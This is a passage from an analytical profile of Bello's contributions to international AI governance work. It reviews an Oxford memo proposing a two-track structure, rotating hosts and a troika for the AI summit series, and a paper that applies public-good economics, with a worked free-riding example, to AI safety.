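In April 2025, Bello took part in a meeting of more than a hundred researchers and policy specialists in Singapore. SCAI lists her as a contributor. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of the conference and was published that May, divides AI safety research into three areas. Assessment covers better ways to measure what AI systems can do and how much harm they might cause. Development covers ways to specify the behaviour designers want, build systems that follow it, and verify the result. Control covers monitoring systems after release and intervening when they go wrong.

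The plan includes both the mathematical verification that Russell favours and the testing he distrusts. It also recommends that rival companies and countries cooperate where they share an interest in safety, much as aircraft makers share information about accidents. FLI had made a similar case for including China in the Paris talks. But the Consensus is a collective document, and the conference's listing does not identify which parts, if any, Bello wrote.

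## Two papers with Oxford researchers

In early 2025 Bello co-authored two papers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), a University of Oxford group that researches ways to govern AI. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) proposed rules for the summits, which had almost none. Two months later, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) used the economic concept of a public good to explain why countries and companies may spend too little on making AI safe.

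Bello signed both papers as a member of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and her part in the first was probably small. The summit memo has 30 authors. Four primary authors did most to shape it, five are main co-authors, and the other 21, including Bello, are secondary co-authors. The second paper has 16 authors, half of whom had also signed the memo. It names Kayla Blomquist and Elisabeth Siegel as equal lead authors and does not rank the rest. Both papers note that authorship does not imply agreement with everything in them, and neither shows who wrote which passages, so a proposal in either is weak evidence of Bello's own views.

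She already knew several of the memo's authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Benjamin Prud'homme and Nicolas Miailhe, from her breakfasts and the Sorbonne symposium. Others worked for Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI.

The memo's author notes call her "a lawyer specialized in AI compliance, international governance and risk management". The English word "lawyer" is too broad to show that she had returned to the bar.

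### A plan for the summits

*The AI Summit Series*, a post from the AI governance research centre GovAI, noted before the Paris summit that there were no public plans for meetings after it.

Velasco and colleagues thought improvising the summits had worked well so far. The first two had produced concrete results and were close enough together to keep pressure on companies. But each host chose its own guests and subjects. The first hosts happened to know a lot about advanced AI, and later hosts might not. No permanent staff kept records or followed up on promises, and the guest list was growing fast.

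Fixed rules would make the series more consistent, but they could also weaken it. A government puts effort into a summit partly because it can shape the event to suit its interests, and that effort helps bring in other leaders. The authors considered political will more important than any particular design, so they recommended only a light structure.

They wanted one summit a year, with a smaller meeting in between where ministers and technical experts would review progress and discuss new research. The early summits, held roughly every six months, left little time to prepare or to carry out earlier promises. A year later, FLI instead asked for more frequent summits.

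They proposed that the secretariat be a small core team that would stay on from one summit to the next and work alongside the host's staff. They also recommended regular contact with the United Nations and the network of AI safety institutes. An independent secretariat would provide more continuity, but governments would have to negotiate its funding and find an organisation to house it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already houses the secretariat of another AI partnership, but China is not an OECD member.

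#### The two tracks

The memo's main recommendation was to keep the summits focused on advanced AI, which it defined as systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. No other international forum specialised in such systems. The memo also proposed splitting each summit in two to make room for the wider subjects France had introduced.

Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, including risks that cross borders and ways to make national rules compatible. Its members would be countries that met agreed criteria, such as strong AI capabilities, expert talent, developed regulation or authority over a leading AI company. Leading AI companies would also attend, perhaps as observers. A steering committee of member countries would set the agenda, and any political declaration would come mainly from this track.

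Track 2 would cover the use of AI in the public interest and its effects on society. The host would set the agenda and invite a much wider group of countries, and the steering committee could suggest others.

The authors named sixteen possible members of Track 1:

- **Europe:** the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom
- **Asia-Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea
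- **Elsewhere:** Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

This list leaves out 13 of the 28 participants the UK invited to Bletchley Park, including all those from Africa and Latin America. The authors wanted the summits to address the needs of poorer countries, and argued that those countries already had a voice in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. But under this plan, most of them could discuss AI's benefits but would be left out of negotiations over its most serious risks. A smaller group might well reach agreement sooner, though the countries outside it would have less reason to respect the result.

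Velasco and colleagues themselves raised a different objection, that a separate track for advanced AI could divide the field artificially. They argued that a dedicated track was justified because advanced AI poses unique challenges and could have an exceptional impact, and because countries need to keep their growing body of rules coherent.

This is a good reason to give advanced AI special attention, but it doesn't settle where to draw the line. The paper would put general cybersecurity outside the core subject and the ways advanced AI worsens cyberattacks inside it, although the same officials would often handle both. The definition also becomes a problem as models improve. If the standard rises with each new model, an older system drops out of Track 1 when a better one overtakes it, even though it is no less dangerous. If the standard stays at the level of January 2025, the track soon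 covers very many systems.

FLI's own call for two tracks probably came from this work. FLI added the call late to its Paris recommendations, publishing it three days after AIGI put the memo by Velasco and colleagues online.

#### Hosts and the troika

Under the memo's plan, hosting would rotate between regions. Track 1 countries in the region whose turn it was could bid, Track 1 members would vote, and the winner would have two years to prepare. The plan favored neutral venues so that all the major AI powers would come. But with the sixteen suggested members, no country in Africa or Latin America would have been eligible to host.

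The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika", an arrangement the G20 already uses. In 2027, the troika would be India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. After the Geneva summit, India would leave and the host for 2029 would join. Each country would help prepare the summit before its own, run its own, and then advise the next host.

The three hosts would plan from a shared multi-year agenda, which the steering committee would keep up to date. Similarly, three successive presidencies of the Council of the European Union agree on an 18-month programme. Each host would still have the final word on what its own summit produced. The authors acknowledged that a large country could dominate the other two, and that a shared plan would make it harder for a host to respond to new developments.

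#### What has happened since

By July 2026 governments had adopted little of this. *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler et al., 2026) found that the series still relied on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. It repeated the case for a more durable secretariat, two tracks and technical meetings between summits. Bello is not among the fourteen authors, but neither are nineteen of her original co-authors, so her absence does not suggest that she changed her mind.

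The choice of hosts has come closest to the memo's plan. Switzerland volunteered in June 2025 to host the 2027 summit and began preparing with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). Swiss President Guy Parmelin formally announced the Geneva summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028, giving it about the two years' notice that the memo recommended.

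Parmelin said he looked forward to working with the Emirates. In October 2026 he called India a key partner for Geneva, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). The three countries therefore have some of the contacts a troika would have, but not its formal role.

Switzerland is not on the memo's list for Track 1, so under the proposed rules it could not have hosted unless the members had admitted it first. Yet it is an obvious choice for a neutral venue. The actual selection process remains unclear to outsiders. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, asked in its *Reflections and Recommendations* how governments would choose future hosts and coordinate their agendas.

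Participation has grown further. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* counted delegates from more than 100 countries in New Delhi. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) said India opened the event to 300,000 people, while Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, reported 600,000 participants. Alanoca and Okolo also reported complaints that companies had too much influence and that organisers had physically kept civil society groups out. A broad Track 2 could have the same problem if it let people attend without giving them influence.

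The Swiss government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the Geneva summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. These look a little like the two tracks, but the announcement does not assign them separate members or agendas. The second priority is also about how people use AI in general, whereas Track 1 would concentrate on the most capable systems and the companies that build them.

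A Swiss federal department is leading the preparations, and Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, is coordinating them. There is no central secretariat, so outside groups provide some of the continuity. *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), from the non-profit Partnership on AI, promised regular calls to gather evidence and recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

The gap between summits has also grown. Geneva will hold its summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, sixteen months after New Delhi. The date comes from La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), a report on the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought several thousand people from more than 170 countries to Geneva in July 2026. The new UN forum gives governments another place for a conversation open to all. This strengthens the argument for Track 1 and weakens the argument for Track 2, which would cover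 much of the same ground as the forum.

### AI safety as a global public good

The second paper takes up an idea already popular among AI scientists. In September 2024, a group from China and the West, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, met in Venice and called on the world to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". The meeting was the third in the series of dialogues that had produced the five red lines.

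Gardels reported in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that the scientists wanted an international body to bring together national safety authorities. They thought developers should have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. They also proposed funds for independent safety research, with a target equal to a third of AI research and development.

Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can prevent others from using it. Together these give four kinds of goods, for which Blomquist and colleagues offered international examples:

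| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivalrous** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: fish in the ocean |
| **Non-rivalrous** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

A global public good is one whose benefits reach the whole world. AI safety partly fits this definition. If a developer prevents a dangerous failure, people in other countries are safer too, and their safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. A published method for testing models remains available however many laboratories use it. But safety research needs specialists and computing power, which are rivalrous and excludable, and a company can patent its methods or keep them secret. Bello and her co-authors argue that safety can be a public good even when some of the tools for achieving it are not.

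They compared four international statements and found no agreement on what the public good was. The Venice scientists mainly meant safety measures and ways to verify them. Another declaration, signed in New York the same month, treated scientific knowledge about AI as the good, and a Chinese report emphasised the ability to govern AI. A UN advisory body included knowledge, standards and the capacity of poorer countries to develop AI. These differences affect what a government would have to pay for. Building computing infrastructure in dozens of countries costs far more than sharing test results.

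#### Free riding

Public goods tend to get too little funding because people can benefit from them without paying, which economists call free riding. A company that invests in safety bears the whole cost, while its competitors and the public share the benefit. A government may likewise hope other countries will do the work.

Suppose a safety measure costs 10 units to fund and, once it exists, gives each of ten states a benefit worth 3. The total benefit is 30, so the states together have a net gain of 20. But a state that funded the measure alone would spend 10 to gain 3, a net loss of 7.

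If the ten states shared the cost equally, each would pay 1 and gain 2 overall. But as few as four states could fund the measure by paying 2.5 each and still come out 0.5 ahead, so every state has a reason to hold back and hope to be one of the six that pay nothing. If too many hold back, nobody funds the measure and all ten lose the benefit.

If one state would instead gain 12, perhaps because it has more AI systems to protect, it would pay the full 10 itself and come out 2 ahead. The other nine would each receive 3 for free. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for a group in which at least one member gains enough to pay the full cost alone. But if the measure cost 15, that state would no longer pay for it alone, even though the total benefit would still be 39.

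Blomquist and colleagues suggested that great powers might provide some AI safety in this way, for example by setting and enforcing standards. They warned that such standards would mainly serve the countries that wrote them, and that powerful states acting separately could still push each other into a race.

A single rich funder is also more useful for some problems than others. The authors distinguished goods that need one breakthrough, goods that depend on the combined effort of many countries, and goods that are only as strong as the weakest participant. A mathematical method for proving that software is safe, which Russell hoped for, could come from one well-funded laboratory and then spread everywhere. Monitoring dangerous AI development is more like controlling an infectious disease, because one country without adequate checks can put the others at risk. A rich state could pay for checks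 abroad, but it would still need those countries' governments to cooperate.

#### The difficulties with the idea

Calling safety a shared responsibility may let the leading developers off too lightly, because they can more easily shift responsibility to others. A few companies and countries build the most powerful systems and have the most control over whether those systems are safe.

Blomquist and colleagues suggested starting with national and regional rules, which keep responsibility clear, and extending them internationally later. Nuclear regulation developed this way. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station led first to safety improvements in the United States and later contributed to international standards. But this approach takes time, and Blomquist and colleagues warned that the opportunity to correct mistakes may disappear once advanced systems are in use.

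Safety work can also make AI more capable. Research into how a model works internally may help people supervise it, but may also help them build a more powerful one, so a government that fears its rivals will hesitate to share the research. The authors called this the "safety-capability paradox". It also allows "safety-washing", in which developers present progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

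Some safety work is easier to share. The authors listed tools that detect harmful content, plans for responding to incidents, and mechanisms for shutting a system down. For more sensitive findings, they suggested trusted intermediaries or partial disclosure. However, they were inconsistent about which safety work can be separated from work that increases capabilities. They cited research into models' inner workings as safety work that can increase capabilities, but later listed interpretability tools, which serve the same purpose, among the work that governments could credibly separate. In practice, someone would probably have to judge each piece of research individually.

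Developing countries have reason to worry about who would decide on safety requirements, which could slow their use of AI for economic growth even though richer countries build most of the risky systems. Similar concerns in climate negotiations led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have a duty to act but not an equal one. Blomquist and colleagues rejected the idea that poorer countries should accept the economic costs now in return for a promise of future abundance. They wanted those countries to take a real part in decisions and to receive technical knowledge and help building their own expertise. This is in some tension with the summit memo, which would have given the central decisions to a small group of leading AI countries.

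They also cited criticism of public goods thinking in other fields. In an article on COVID-19 vaccines, Nivedita Saksena argued that the approach reduces the state's role to correcting market failures and draws attention away from deeper inequalities in access. The same objection applies to AI safety, where a calculation like the one with ten states can show that everyone would gain from a measure, but not whether the shares are fair or whether people have a right to protection regardless of the total benefit.

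#### The research agenda

The paper recommends no specific policy and ends with a long list of research questions. Some are about money, such as how to fund safety research when others can use the results for free, and how to keep companies investing if they are expected to share what they learn. Others are about measurement, such as how to tell real safety improvements from safety-washing, and how to check whether the benefits reach different regions. The list also includes which minimum safety requirements should apply everywhere, and how countries could verify each other's safety work without exposing legitimate secrets.

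The paper's examples give mixed evidence on how far calling something a global public good has led countries to act together. Countries cooperated effectively to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but during the pandemic they failed to distribute vaccines fairly. The label can explain why countries would benefit from cooperating, but governments still have to agree on who pays and how to check that they do.
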